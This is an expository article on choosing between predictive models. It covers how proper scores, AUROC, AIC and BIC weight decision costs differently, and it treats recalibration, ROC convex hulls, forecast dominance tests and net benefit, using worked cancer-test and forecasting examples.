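Log loss = ∫₀¹ Regret(c) / (c(1 − c)) dc

Log loss gives regret a weight of 4 at a cost ratio of 50% and 101 at a cost ratio of 1%, so it depends much more on users for whom one kind of error is far worse than the other. Accuracy at a threshold of 50% depends only on regret at a cost ratio of 50%.

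These weights explain why the specific test T beat the sensitive test S on both probability scores, even though S was the better choice for finding cancer in the lymph nodes. If users act on the observed frequency of disease after each test result, S has lower regret for cost ratios between 2.4% and 20%, and T has lower regret between 20% and 71%. Outside those ranges the tests tie, because users would treat everyone or no one whatever the result.

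| | S's gain, cost ratios of 2.4% to 20% | T's gain, cost ratios of 20% to 71% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.007 | 0.028 |
| Log loss | 0.037 | 0.062 |

T has the wider range, so it does better on both scores. Its advantage is relatively smaller under log loss, which gives more weight to low cost ratios. But a surgeon with a cost ratio of 10% should choose S, and the regret of users at 50% is irrelevant to that surgeon. Averaging only over users' plausible cost ratios avoids this problem.

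AUROC also has an interpretation in terms of regret, provided the model is calibrated. Use each case's predicted probability in turn as the cost ratio, and average the resulting regrets. With π as the prevalence,

AUROC = 1 − average regret / (2π(1 − π))

In the example with 1,000 cases, the original model has a regret of 0.07 at a cost ratio of 10% and 0.15 at 50%. It predicts 10% for half the cases and 50% for the other half, so the average regret is 0.11, and 1 − 0.11/0.42 gives the AUROC of 0.738. AUROC therefore averages regret over different mixtures of cost ratios for two models whose predictions are spread differently. The statistician David Hand objected to this in 2009, arguing that the cost of missing a cancer should not depend on which model is being tested.

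Flores and colleagues accept Hand's objection when users decide about each case separately. They consider AUROC appropriate when a fixed but still unknown number of places, such as intensive-care beds, must go to the highest-scoring cases, because then only the order of the cases matters.

### Proper scores and imperfect models

A model that reports the true probabilities has the lowest possible regret at every cost ratio, so it has the best expected result on every proper score, however that score weights the cost ratios. But if one imperfect model has lower regret than another at some cost ratios and higher regret at the rest, which one scores better depends on the weights.

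Suppose that an event has a true probability of 80%, one model says 95% and another says 62%.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (true) | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| 95% | 0.183 | 0.640 |
| 62% | 0.192 | 0.576 |

With the forecast of 95%, only users with cost ratios between 80% and 95% act when they should not, and with the forecast of 62%, only users with cost ratios between 62% and 80% fail to act when they should. The first range is narrower, so 95% has the better Brier score. But log loss puts a weight of 21 on a cost ratio of 95% and only 4.2 on one of 62%, which is enough to give 62% the better log loss.

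Machete (2012) proved in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* that such reversals follow a pattern for yes-or-no events. When two forecasts miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions, their Brier scores tie and log loss favours the one closer to 50%. The spherical score, which is also strictly proper, favours the one further from 50%. It divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities, and higher is better in this form. If the true probability is 80%, forecasts of 65% and 95% tie on the Brier score, but 65% scores better on log loss and 95% scores better on the spherical score.

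The same disagreement occurs with forecasts of numerical quantities. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to these forecasts. For every possible value, it takes the squared error of the predicted probability that the outcome will be no higher than that value, and adds up these errors. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) considers outcomes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and two forecasters who both get the mean right but predict standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The narrow forecast does better on CRPS, with an expected score of 0.610 against 0.656 for the wide one, but the wide forecast does better on log loss, by 0.49.

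Du argues that log loss should always be among the measures reported, because for a continuous quantity it is essentially the only proper score that depends solely on the probability density given to what actually happened. CRPS also gives credit for probability placed near the outcome, so it can rank a forecast that gave the actual outcome no probability above one that gave it a good deal. Whether that is a defect depends on the use. For someone planning flood defences, a forecast that is slightly off may be nearly as good as an exact one. Neyman (2024) argues more narrowly in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* that log loss suits people who need to distinguish very low probabilities from extremely low ones.

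*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) concludes that these disagreements are unavoidable even with infinite data, so the choice of score has to depend on the application.

Fixing the target does not solve the problem either. Infinitely many scores are consistent for the mean. They have the form

L(y, x) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

where x is the forecast, y is the outcome and φ is any strictly convex function. Squared error is the case φ(x) = x². Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, proved that all of these scores rank two forecasters in the same order if three conditions hold:

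- one forecaster has all the information that the other has;
- neither forecaster's model contains estimation error;
- both models are correctly specified, meaning that they can represent the true mean given the information they use.

If any one of the conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the score.

One of Patton's examples breaks only the first condition. An outcome is the sum of three independent parts: a local effect of +1 or −1 with equal probability, a crisis effect of −5 that occurs 5% of the time, and random noise with a variance of 1. One forecaster sees the local effect in advance, the other sees the crisis effect, and both make the best possible use of what they know. The crisis forecaster has the lower expected squared error, 2.00 against 2.19. The ranking reverses under the loss given by φ(x) = 8e^(x/2), which penalizes an error more when the outcome is above the forecast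 than when it is the same distance below. Failing to foresee a crisis then matters less, and the expected loss is 1.79 for the local forecaster and 2.12 for the crisis forecaster.

Estimation error can have the same effect. Patton simulated a series similar to US inflation, in which each value depended on the previous five. A model of the correct form, with coefficients estimated from 100 observations, had higher squared error than the rule that the next value will equal the last. The model did better than the rule on scores that treated errors above and below the forecast very unequally.

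Patton also compared actual forecasts of inflation from 1982 to 2016. On squared error, the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts did better than those from a survey of professional forecasters, which did better than those from a survey of consumers. Both orderings reversed under some other scores consistent for the mean. But none of the differences was statistically significant, so the reversals illustrate the problem but don't show that it affected these forecasters.

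Patton's result weakens one half of Gneiting's advice, which is to name the target quantity. Naming it is enough to compare forecasters who meet all three conditions, but real forecasters rarely do. Patton therefore recommends announcing the specific score in advance, so that forecasters can fit their models to it.

A model trained on a particular score can still do worse on that score than a model trained on another. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, fine-tuned TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data, on different scores from a family that includes CRPS. The version trained with the family's parameter at 0.5 ranked among the best on every score they tested from the family, while versions trained at higher values often did worse than other versions on the score they were trained on. Landsgesell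 and colleagues suggest that the limited training budget and other settings may be responsible, but their experiments do not separate these factors. An analyst should therefore compare candidates on the chosen score rather than assume that the one trained on it is best.

### Different penalties for complexity

AIC and BIC can disagree even though both start from the same log-likelihood. Suppose that adding one parameter to a model fitted to 1,000 cases raises the log-likelihood by 2.

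| | Change from the penalty | Change from better fit | Total (negative is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | +2 | −4 | −2 |
| BIC | +log 1,000 = +6.9 | −4 | +2.9 |

AIC favours larger models than BIC does. Under AIC, an extra parameter is worth adding if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1, regardless of the number of cases, N. Under BIC, the rise must exceed half the natural log of N, which is 3.5 with 1,000 cases and 6.9 with a million. A rise of 2 would be enough under BIC only with 54 cases or fewer.

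The penalties differ because the criteria measure different things. AIC estimates how well a fitted model will predict new cases, and its penalty corrects for how much better, on average, the model predicts the cases used to fit it. BIC approximates how probable each model is given the data, assuming the models were about equally probable beforehand. In the example, a BIC difference of 2.9 means odds of roughly 4 to 1 in favour of the smaller model.

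AIC and BIC can disagree about a useless extra parameter however much data there is. AIC selects a parameter if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1, which a useless parameter does by chance about 16% of the time in large samples. BIC selects a useless parameter about 0.9% of the time with 1,000 cases, and the rate falls towards zero as cases accumulate. If the parameter has a real effect, the log-likelihood gain grows in proportion to the number of cases, so both criteria eventually select it. Until then, BIC can exclude a parameter that would have improved predictions.

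AIC is the closer match for someone who wants predictions, but the choice matters little in this example because the AIC difference of 2 amounts to an expected improvement of 0.001 in log loss per new case. An analyst with enough data to set some aside can compare log loss on cases that neither model has used, instead of relying on either penalty. This also works for models such as neural networks, whose effective number of parameters is hard to count.

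### A drug-response ranking that changed with the metric

In *The Metric Picks the Winner*, Bisht and Agarwal (2026) describe how the choice of measure nearly led them to the wrong model. They were entering a contest to predict how a drug changes the activity of 12,995 genes in a line of human immune cells. The data covered 14,026 compounds, and they tested each model on compounds whose core chemical structure did not appear in its training data.

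The contest scored entries by a weighted average of squared errors across genes. Bisht and Agarwal did not have the official weights at first, so they used a proxy that gave each gene a fixed weight, lower for genes whose activity varied more. The official weights differed for each compound and were concentrated on the genes it affected most.

| Model | Proxy metric (rank) | Official metric (rank) |
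|---|---|---|
| Neural network using chemical features | 0.1113 (2) | 0.4977 (1) |
| Neural network that also uses similarity to known compounds | 0.1123 (3) | 0.5008 (2) |
| Average response of the most similar known compounds | 0.1166 (6) | 0.5105 (3) |
| Ridge regression on chemical features | 0.1128 (4) | 0.5109 (4) |
| Ridge regression on fingerprints | 0.1100 (1) | 0.5126 (5) |
| Average response of all training compounds | 0.1155 (5) | 0.5390 (6) |

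Ridge regression on molecular fingerprints fell from first place to fifth when the official metric replaced the proxy. Ridge regression is a linear model that penalizes large coefficients, and a fingerprint encodes the chemical fragments in a molecule. Using the proxy, Bisht and Agarwal had concluded that a simple linear model was the one to beat and that neural networks were not worth the trouble. An influential 2025 comparison by Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders had reached a similar conclusion about predicting the effects of genetic changes.

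Bisht and Agarwal write that the two metrics rank the models "almost in reverse", which overstates the change. The rank correlation between the two columns is about +0.2, where −1 would be a complete reversal and 0 no relationship. Of the 15 pairs of models, 9 keep their order and 6 switch. Four of the six switches involve ridge regression on fingerprints, and the other two involve the average of similar compounds. Both neural networks rank in the top three on both metrics.

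The change at the top still matters, and noise is unlikely to explain the official result. On 5,611 held-out compounds, the second neural network in the table beat ridge regression on fingerprints by 0.012, with a 95% interval of 0.010 to 0.014. The evidence for the proxy ranking is weaker, because ridge regression led by only 0.0013 and the significance tests used the official metric. Bisht and Agarwal also scored the neural networks on only two of the five data splits under the official metric, because each fit was slow.

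Both metrics use squared error, so both have the mean as their target, but they weight the error on each gene differently. Bisht and Agarwal argue that ridge regression produces smooth predictions close to the average response, which hurts its score little when the weights don't depend on each compound's effects. The official metric penalises such predictions on exactly the genes where a drug's effect departs from the average. This explanation fits the table, although they did not test it separately.

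The proxy also influenced the design of Bisht and Agarwal's own model. They tried giving the neural network a summary of similar compounds' responses, but dropped the idea because it made the proxy score 1.9% worse. Averaging the responses of similar compounds ranked last under the proxy but third under the official metric, so they say they would need to repeat the experiment.

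## Removing models that are never the best choice

An analyst can drop a model that no user would choose, however they weigh different kinds of error. But a model sometimes scores poorly because of probabilities that are easy to correct, so the analyst should correct them before dropping any model.

### Recalibrating first

Recalibration replaces each predicted probability with an estimate of how often the event happens among cases given that prediction. The analyst learns each model's replacement rule from cases that the model was not trained on, then compares the recalibrated models on another set of cases.

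Platt scaling fits a logistic curve with two parameters, a and b, to the model's score s:

new probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bs))

Isotonic regression assumes only that the event never becomes less frequent as the score rises. Suppose a model gives four equally large groups probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens in 10%, 30%, 20% and 60% of them. The drop from 30% to 20% breaks the assumption, so the method merges the two middle groups, and the new probabilities are 10%, 25%, 25% and 60%.

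Platt scaling needs fewer cases than isotonic regression, but it can correct only errors that a logistic curve can describe. Isotonic regression is more flexible but fits noise more easily. It can never make the Brier score worse on the cases used to fit it, so an improvement on those cases is weak evidence that it will help on new ones.

Platt scaling with a positive slope b preserves the order of the cases, so the AUROC stays the same. Isotonic regression changes the order only by creating ties. Both methods can greatly improve the Brier score and log loss, so they can remove a conflict in which one model has the better AUROC and another has the better probability scores.

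*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compared forecasts of whether a solar flare would occur the next day and measured their miscalibration with isotonic regression. The last column below is the Brier score minus that miscalibration.

| Source of forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.138 |
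| Royal Observatory of Belgium | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.158 |
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.177 |
| Trinity College Dublin | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.159 |

The Dublin forecasts have the worst Brier score of the four, although they discriminate better than the Korean ones. After recalibration, they score much better than the Korean forecasts and about the same as the Belgian ones. Dimitriadis and colleagues fitted the recalibration to the same 577 days on which they scored it, so the gains on new days would probably be smaller.

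An analyst can't always count on recalibration after deployment. The users may have no outcome data of their own, or the event may be more or less common where they work. At a prevalence of 20%, a patient who tests positive on the sensitive test S has a 32% chance of disease. At a clinic with a prevalence of 5%, the chance is 9% if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A surgeon there who trusted the 32% figure and used a risk threshold of 15% for operating would operate on every patient who tested positive, even though their actual risk was below the threshold.

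If sensitivity and specificity stay the same and the new prevalence is known, the analyst can recompute the probabilities. Otherwise, the fair comparison uses the probabilities that users will see. A user with enough local outcomes can also choose the threshold that works best on those outcomes. Flores and colleagues point out that this amounts to recalibrating the model.

### A test that is never the cheapest

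Now add a third test, U, to the sensitive test S and the specific test T. U has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 70%. Among 1,000 patients, 200 of them with the disease, it misses 60 cases and leads to 240 unnecessary operations. Its regret is 0.24c + 0.06(1 − c), and the same calculation for the other tests gives three straight lines:

Regret of S = 0.01 + 0.39c

Regret of T = 0.10 − 0.06c

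Regret of U = 0.06 + 0.18c

| Cost ratio | S | T | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.049 | 0.094 | 0.078 |
| 20% | 0.088 | 0.088 | 0.096 |
| 30% | 0.127 | 0.082 | 0.114 |

U has a lower cost than T only when the cost ratio is below 16.7%, and a lower cost than S only when it is above 23.8%. These ranges don't overlap, so at every cost ratio at least one of S and T has a lower cost than U. Comparing sensitivity and specificity two tests at a time would not reveal this, because U has better specificity than S and better sensitivity than T.

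In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett give a method for finding the models that are never the best choice, however many candidates there are. They plot each test as a point, with its false positive rate (1 minus specificity) on the horizontal axis and its sensitivity on the vertical axis. A model that outputs probabilities contributes one point for each possible threshold. They also add the points (0, 0) for treating nobody and (1, 1) for treating everybody. The ROC convex hull is the line a string would follow if stretched tight over the top of all these points.

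S is at (0.50, 0.95), T is at (0.05, 0.50) and U is at (0.30, 0.70). The line from T to S has a height of 0.75 at a false positive rate of 0.30, so U lies below the hull. To see why a point below the hull can never be the cheapest, write regret in terms of the two rates, with π as the prevalence:

Regret = c(1 − π) × false positive rate + (1 − c)π × (1 − sensitivity)

For a given cost ratio, all points with the same regret lie on a straight line with slope c(1 − π) / ((1 − c)π), and higher lines mean lower regret. A line with that slope, moved down from the top left of the plot, always reaches a point on the hull before any point below the hull. The line from T to S has a slope of 1, so at a prevalence of 20%, S and T tie when the cost ratio is also 20%.

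Provost and Fawcett also prove that a user can reach any point on the hull by choosing between two tests at random. Giving S to five patients in nine and T to the other four produces a specificity of 70% and a sensitivity of 75%. This combination finds ten more cases per 1,000 patients than U does, with the same number of unnecessary operations.

U could still be worth keeping in one situation. Suppose a hospital can't accept a false positive rate above 30%. S exceeds that limit, and T finds only half the cases, so U is the best single test. The random mixture does even better, but doctors may refuse to choose a patient's test at random.

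Drummond and Holte's cost curves, introduced in 2000, make the same comparison with cost on the vertical axis. The horizontal axis combines the cost ratio and the prevalence into one number, w:

w = π(1 − c) / (π(1 − c) + (1 − π)c)

Cost = w × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − w) × false positive rate

Each test's cost is again a straight line. As w goes from 0 to 1, the cost of S falls from 0.50 to 0.05, the cost of T rises from 0.05 to 0.50, and the cost of U stays at 0.30. The lines for S and T cross at 0.275, which is below U. Because w covers every combination of costs and prevalence, U never has the lowest cost at any prevalence, as long as the sensitivities and specificities stay the same.

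### Dominance between probability forecasts

The convex hull assumes that users find the best threshold for each model. A Murphy diagram instead plots regret against the cost ratio c for users who take the model's probabilities at face value and act when the probability is at least c, so miscalibration counts against a model. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, named the diagram after Allan Murphy, the meteorologist who wrote the history of Finley's tornado forecasts.

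One model dominates another if its regret curve is never above the other's and is below it somewhere. Every proper score is a weighted average of regret over cost ratios, so the dominant model does at least as well on every such score. Ehm and colleagues call this forecast dominance and show that it can be checked in a dataset in a finite number of steps. As the cost ratio rises from one predicted probability to the next, no case's classification changes, so the numbers of false positives and false negatives stay fixed and regret changes linearly. The analyst therefore needs to compare the models only at the predicted probabilities and just to either side of them.

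In the solar flare data, the Dublin forecasts have lower regret than the Korean ones at cost ratios up to about 30% and higher regret above 50%, so neither dominates. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that for two calibrated models, Murphy curves cross exactly as often as ROC curves do. After recalibration, the Dublin ROC curve lies above the Korean one throughout, so the recalibrated Dublin forecasts are better for every user. An analyst who compared only these two, before recalibrating, would have kept both. NOAA's forecasts dominate the Korean ones even without recalibration. After recalibration, NOAA's ROC curve lies above the other three, so NOAA's forecasts are the only candidate left of the four.

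When two models meet Patton's three conditions, their ranking is the same on every score, and one is certain to dominate the other. Real models rarely meet these conditions, so the analyst still has to check for dominance.

### Testing dominance statistically

One curve can lie below another by chance. Ehm and colleagues drew a 95% interval around the difference at each threshold, but the 95% applies to each interval separately, not to all of them together. With ten independent comparisons between equally good models, there is a 40% chance that at least one interval excludes zero.

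*Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (Pohle, Zahn and Lerch, 2026) constructs wider bands that contain all the true values at once with a chosen probability. The simplest version, the Bonferroni band, divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons, so ten comparisons would each use a 99.5% interval to give 95% coverage overall. Another version uses the bootstrap to account for the correlation between comparisons. The method works for any list of average scores, so an analyst could apply it to the difference in regret at a series of cost ratios. If the whole band is below zero, the evidence supports dominance over that range. The range has to exclude extreme cost ratios, where users treat everyone or no one whichever model they have and the difference shrinks to zero.

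Ehm and Krüger (2017), in *Forecast dominance testing via sign randomization*, instead test the hypothesis that model A dominates model B:

1. For each case, compute A's regret minus B's at every cost ratio.
2. Average these curves over the cases and measure the area where the average is above zero, which is where A did worse.
3. Toss a coin for each case and, on heads, reverse the sign of its whole curve. Recompute the area, and repeat this 1,000 times.
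4. Reject the hypothesis if the real area is larger than 95% of the areas from step 3.

Ehm and Krüger applied the test to 186 quarters of US recession forecasts from a survey of professional forecasters and from a simple statistical model. The hypothesis that the model dominates the survey had a p-value of 0.010, or 0.002 with a version of the test that squares the differences. The hypothesis that the survey dominates the model had a p-value of 0.99. This is consistent with the survey dominating but doesn't establish it, because the test can miss a range in which the survey is worse when the sample is small. The guarantee on the test's error rate depends on an inequality that Ehm and Krüger conjecture but have not proved, although the rate was close to the intended 5% in their simulations.

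Crossings can also result from noise. Ehm and colleagues found a crossing between the professional and consumer inflation surveys that Patton compared, but the difference between the surveys was not significant at any threshold.

### The Pareto frontier

Analysts with several measures and no stated costs often use the Pareto frontier. A model is on the frontier unless another candidate is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Unlike a Murphy diagram, the frontier can include measures unrelated to errors, such as running time.

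A model can be on the frontier even if it is never the best choice. S, T and U are all on the frontier for sensitivity and specificity, but U never has the lowest weighted sum of errors. U stays on the frontier because no single model beats it on both measures. To rule it out when minimising regret, it is enough that some other model, possibly a different one for each relative weighting of the two kinds of error, has a lower weighted sum. Provost and Fawcett note that when performance is a weighted sum of the measures, the frontier that matters is the convex hull.

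Keeping only the models on the frontier can also discard a model that somebody should choose. T beats S on accuracy, the Brier score, log loss and McFadden's R-squared, and the two tie on AUROC, so S is off the frontier for these five measures. But S has the lowest cost at every cost ratio between 2.4% and 20%, a range that none of the five measures isolates. An analyst should build the frontier only from measures that matter to the user in their own right. Adding more measures to be safe usually leaves more models on the frontier.

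### How often dominance settles the choice

Provost and Fawcett looked for a single model that was best however heavily each type of error was weighted. They found one for only 1 of the 10 public datasets in their own study with Ron Kohavi, and for none of the six medical datasets on which Andrew Bradley had earlier compared six learning methods.

| Dataset | Models that are cheapest at some cost ratio | Changes of winner across all cost ratios |
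|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Bagged trees | 0 |
| Road | Naive Bayes, bagged trees | 1 |
| CRX | Naive Bayes, bagged trees | 3 |
| Satimage | Naive Bayes, bagged trees, two nearest-neighbour models | 6 |

Bagged trees average the predictions of many decision trees. A single decision tree was also a candidate, but it did not have the lowest expected cost at any cost ratio in any of the four cases. One model rarely dominated all the others, but using the hull still shortened the list of candidates. Provost and Fawcett treated the estimated curves as accurate, so sampling noise may account for some of the changes in which model is best, especially those that last only over a narrow range of costs.

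Dominance between two models is easier to achieve, but it also seems uncommon. Ehm and colleagues found it in 3 of 45 pairs in artificial data designed to resemble ten people's forecasts of 21 world events. Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, call it "very rare in practice" for calibrated forecasts of quantities, but give no count.

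### When the curves cross

The user may not need a model that is best at every cost ratio. In one of Provost and Fawcett's examples, a false alarm costs between $10 and $20 and a missed case between $200 and $250, so the cost ratio is between 3.8% and 9.1%. Three models are on the hull, but one is the best throughout that range, so the user can choose it knowing the costs only roughly. If the costs change from month to month, as they can in fraud detection, Provost and Fawcett recommend keeping all the models on the hull and switching between them.

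Delong and Wüthrich prove a weaker form of dominance for two calibrated models whose curves cross once. The model with the more variable predictions is better on a large class of scores, but not on all of them. The expected squared error of a calibrated model is the variance of the outcome minus the variance of the predictions, so the model with the more variable predictions has the lower expected squared error. Squared error gives every threshold equal weight, and a model that is better with equal weights must also be better when the weights shift steadily towards the end of the range where it is already better.

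The same reasoning applies to S and T, whose regret lines cross once, at 20%. T has the better Brier score and lower regret above 20%, so it also does better on any score whose weights never fall as the cost ratio rises. Below 20%, S still has lower regret.

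## Computing expected utility when the costs of errors are known

Neither S nor T dominates the other, but a user who can put numbers on the harm of a missed case and of an unnecessary operation can choose between them by expected utility, the average value of the outcomes that follow from acting on a test's results. The calculation has six steps:

1. Name the decision that the prediction will inform, such as whether to remove a patient's lymph nodes.
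2. List the four possible outcomes: the patient has the disease or not, and the doctor treats or doesn't.
3. Give each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is.
4. Use the utilities to find the decision threshold, the probability at which treating and not treating are equally good.
5. Apply the threshold to each model's predictions for cases with known outcomes, and count how often each of the four outcomes occurs.
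6. Average the utilities over all cases, and choose the option with the highest average.

### Deriving the threshold

Liu, Wei and Lehmann (2023), in *Applicability Area*, give the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. In the lymph node example, the worst outcome is leaving a spreading cancer untreated, and the best is withholding treatment from a patient whose cancer has not spread. Suppose a surgeon places the other two outcomes on this scale as follows.

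| | Cancer has spread | Cancer has not spread |
|---|---|---|
| Operate | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Don't operate | 0 | 1 |

The figure of 0.96 means that the surgeon considers an unnecessary operation exactly as good as a gamble with a 96% chance of the best outcome and a 4% chance of the worst.

Operating raises utility by B = 0.76 if the cancer has spread and lowers it by H = 0.04 if it has not. When the probability of spread is p, the expected gain from operating is pB and the expected loss is (1 − p)H. These are equal at the threshold

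t = H / (H + B) = 0.04 / 0.80 = 5%

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer described this way of making treatment decisions in 1975. Since a false positive costs H and a false negative costs B, t equals the cost ratio c.

Adding a constant to all four utilities, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves t unchanged. The surgeon therefore needs only the ratio of B to H, which is 19 here. *The continuous net benefit* (2024) points out that one can also infer the ratio from a user's threshold. A surgeon who can't put a utility on each outcome may still be able to say how many unnecessary operations are acceptable for each additional cancer treated.

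These calculations count events that would happen without treatment. When the decision is whether to prescribe statins, for example, a true positive is someone who takes them and would otherwise have had a heart attack or stroke. If many people in the evaluation data were already taking statins, the recorded outcomes would understate the number of true positives.

### Averaging the utilities

The surgeon can now multiply the counts for S and T by the utilities. The comparison should include the default policies of operating on everyone and on no one, since either may be better than using a test.

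| Policy, per 1,000 patients | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use test S | 190 | 10 | 400 | 400 | 0.928 |
| Use test T | 100 | 100 | 40 | 760 | 0.874 |
| Operate on everyone | 200 | 0 | 800 | 0 | 0.920 |
| Operate on no one | 0 | 200 | 0 | 800 | 0.800 |

S is the best option for this surgeon. T is worse than operating on everyone, despite its 86% accuracy.

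The idea of comparing forecasts with what people would do without them goes back at least to 1890. Murphy describes a paper from that year in which Nichols argued that the value of official rain forecasts is the gain over decisions based on experience and ordinary weather signs.

### From expected utility to net benefit

Net benefit expresses the same comparison without the four separate utilities. Take operating on no one as the starting point. Each true positive then adds B to the total utility and each false positive subtracts H, so

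Average utility = average utility of treating no one + B × TP/N − H × FP/N

*Tailored Bayes*, a paper on building models for unequal error costs, derives net benefit by subtracting the utility of treating no one. Dividing what remains by B, and using the fact that H/B = t/(1 − t), gives

Net benefit = TP/N − FP/N × t/(1 − t)

S raises average utility by 0.128 over operating on no one, and dividing that gain by 0.76 gives a net benefit of 0.169. Assel and colleagues published the figures below for thresholds of 5%, 10% and 20%. The last column uses the same formula at a threshold of 40%.

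| Policy | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use test S | 0.1689 | 0.1456 | 0.0900 | −0.0767 |
| Use test T | 0.0979 | 0.0956 | 0.0900 | 0.0733 |
| Treat everyone | 0.1579 | 0.1111 | 0 | −0.3333 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 5%, the advantage of S over T is 0.071 true positives per patient, equivalent to finding 71 more cases per 1,000 patients with no additional unnecessary operations. Per 1,000 patients, S finds 90 more cases than T but leads to 360 more unnecessary operations. This threshold treats 19 unnecessary operations as offsetting one case found, so the extra operations offset about 19 of the 90 extra cases.

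The choice between S and T changes at a threshold of 20%, where the regret lines crossed, because S leads to four extra unnecessary operations for each extra case it finds, which is the most a surgeon with that threshold would accept. At any threshold below 11.6%, T also does worse than treating everyone.

A high threshold is appropriate when the treatment is dangerous. In another of Assel and colleagues' examples, 70% of patients have the disease and the threshold is 80%. A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a net benefit of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

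At any single threshold, net benefit ranks models in the same order as regret. Flores and colleagues prove that

Net benefit = π − regret / (1 − c)

where π is the prevalence. Using operating on everyone as the starting point doesn't change the order either. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, distinguish net benefit for the treated, which is the version above, from net benefit for the untreated:

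TN/N − FN/N × (1 − t)/t

This measure counts patients correctly spared treatment, minus a penalty for missed cases. At 5% it is 0.21 for S and −1.14 for T. The negative value confirms that T is worse than treating everyone.

### Peirce's formula and decision curves

The formula is much older than its current name. In *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*, the 1884 reply to Finley, Peirce also gave an expression for the average profit from a forecast. Murphy considers it quite possibly the first mathematical treatment of the economic value of weather forecasts. If a correct warning brings a profit p and a false alarm a loss l, then

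Average profit = (p × TP − l × FP) / N

Dividing by p gives net benefit, as *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on breast radiotherapy, shows.

Under Peirce's formula, the 28 correct warnings and 72 false alarms in Finley's table of tornado forecasts bring a total profit of 28p − 72l, where p is the profit from a correct warning and l is the loss from a false alarm. Never warning brings zero, and always warning brings 51p − 2,752l. Finley's forecasts are therefore the best of the three for anyone whose p is between 2.6 and 117 times l. Below that range, Gilbert's constant forecast of "no tornado" is best, and above it, warning every time is best.

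Peirce's other measure, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, implies a value for this ratio. It ranks forecasts in the same order as average profit does when p/l equals the number of tornado-free occasions divided by the number of tornadoes, which is 54 in Finley's data. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, notes that this measure is identical to the index Youden proposed for medical tests in 1950. Beh also quotes Peirce's remark that questions with more than two answers would require relative values for the different kinds of mistakes. Peirce claimed to have a solution but didn't include it in his paper. In such cases, the user can assign a utility to every combination of action and outcome, then take the action with the highest expected utility.

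Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curves in 2006. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* explains that they wanted a method that was more informative about clinical value than discrimination or calibration, but easier to use than a full decision analysis. Their method uses the threshold to set the ratio of loss to profit, so the user supplies only one number. The analyst computes each model's net benefit at every threshold in a reasonable range and plots it as a curve, alongside curves for treating everyone and treating no one. A user then finds their own threshold on the horizontal axis and picks the option whose curve is highest there.

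Expected utility puts the effects of discrimination and calibration on one scale. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on confidence intervals for net benefit, describes two models for predicting the result of a prostate biopsy. The Sunnybrook model had a higher AUROC than the PCPT model (0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor can't choose between the models from those two facts alone, but can by comparing their net benefit at the doctor's threshold, because both poor discrimination and miscalibration tend to lower it.

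### What a threshold of 10% means

Doctors can use ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Experts often recommend advanced surgery when the probability of malignancy is at least 10%. Van Calster and colleagues explain that using this threshold means accepting up to nine false positives for each true positive. The threshold is therefore right for someone who thinks the benefit of advanced surgery for a malignant tumour is nine times the harm of performing it for a benign one.

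Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a doctor accepts 19 false positives per true positive, and at 40%, 1.5. Van Calster and colleagues take this range to mean that a probability below 5% would always be too low for advanced surgery and one above 40% would always be too high for conservative surgery.

The limit of nine applies to patients whose risk is at the threshold. Most patients above it have a higher risk, so the overall ratio is much lower. Among the 894 women in the evaluation, ADNEX put 578 at or above 10%. Of these, 414 had malignant tumours and 164 had benign ones, or 0.4 false positives per true positive. Of the 316 women below the threshold, 20 had malignant tumours.

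Net benefit = 414/894 − (1/9) × 164/894 = 0.443

Advanced surgery for everyone would have a net benefit of 0.428. Compared with that policy, ADNEX spares 296 women unnecessary advanced surgery and misses 20 cancers. This is 14.8 women spared per missed cancer, more than the nine needed to make the exchange worthwhile. Van Calster and colleagues found that ADNEX had a higher net benefit than both default policies throughout the range from 5% to 40%.

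They advise against choosing a threshold by maximising a statistical measure. Someone who maximises Youden's index implicitly assumes that the best threshold equals the prevalence. In this dataset the prevalence was 49%, above every threshold the clinicians considered reasonable.

### When only K cases can be treated

So far, the surgeon could operate on everyone above the threshold. If there are places for only K patients, the sensible policy is to take the K with the highest predicted risk. Every place then goes to either a true positive or a false positive, so FP = K − TP. Substituting this into net benefit, with w = t/(1 − t), gives

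Net benefit = [(1 + w) × TP − w × K] / N

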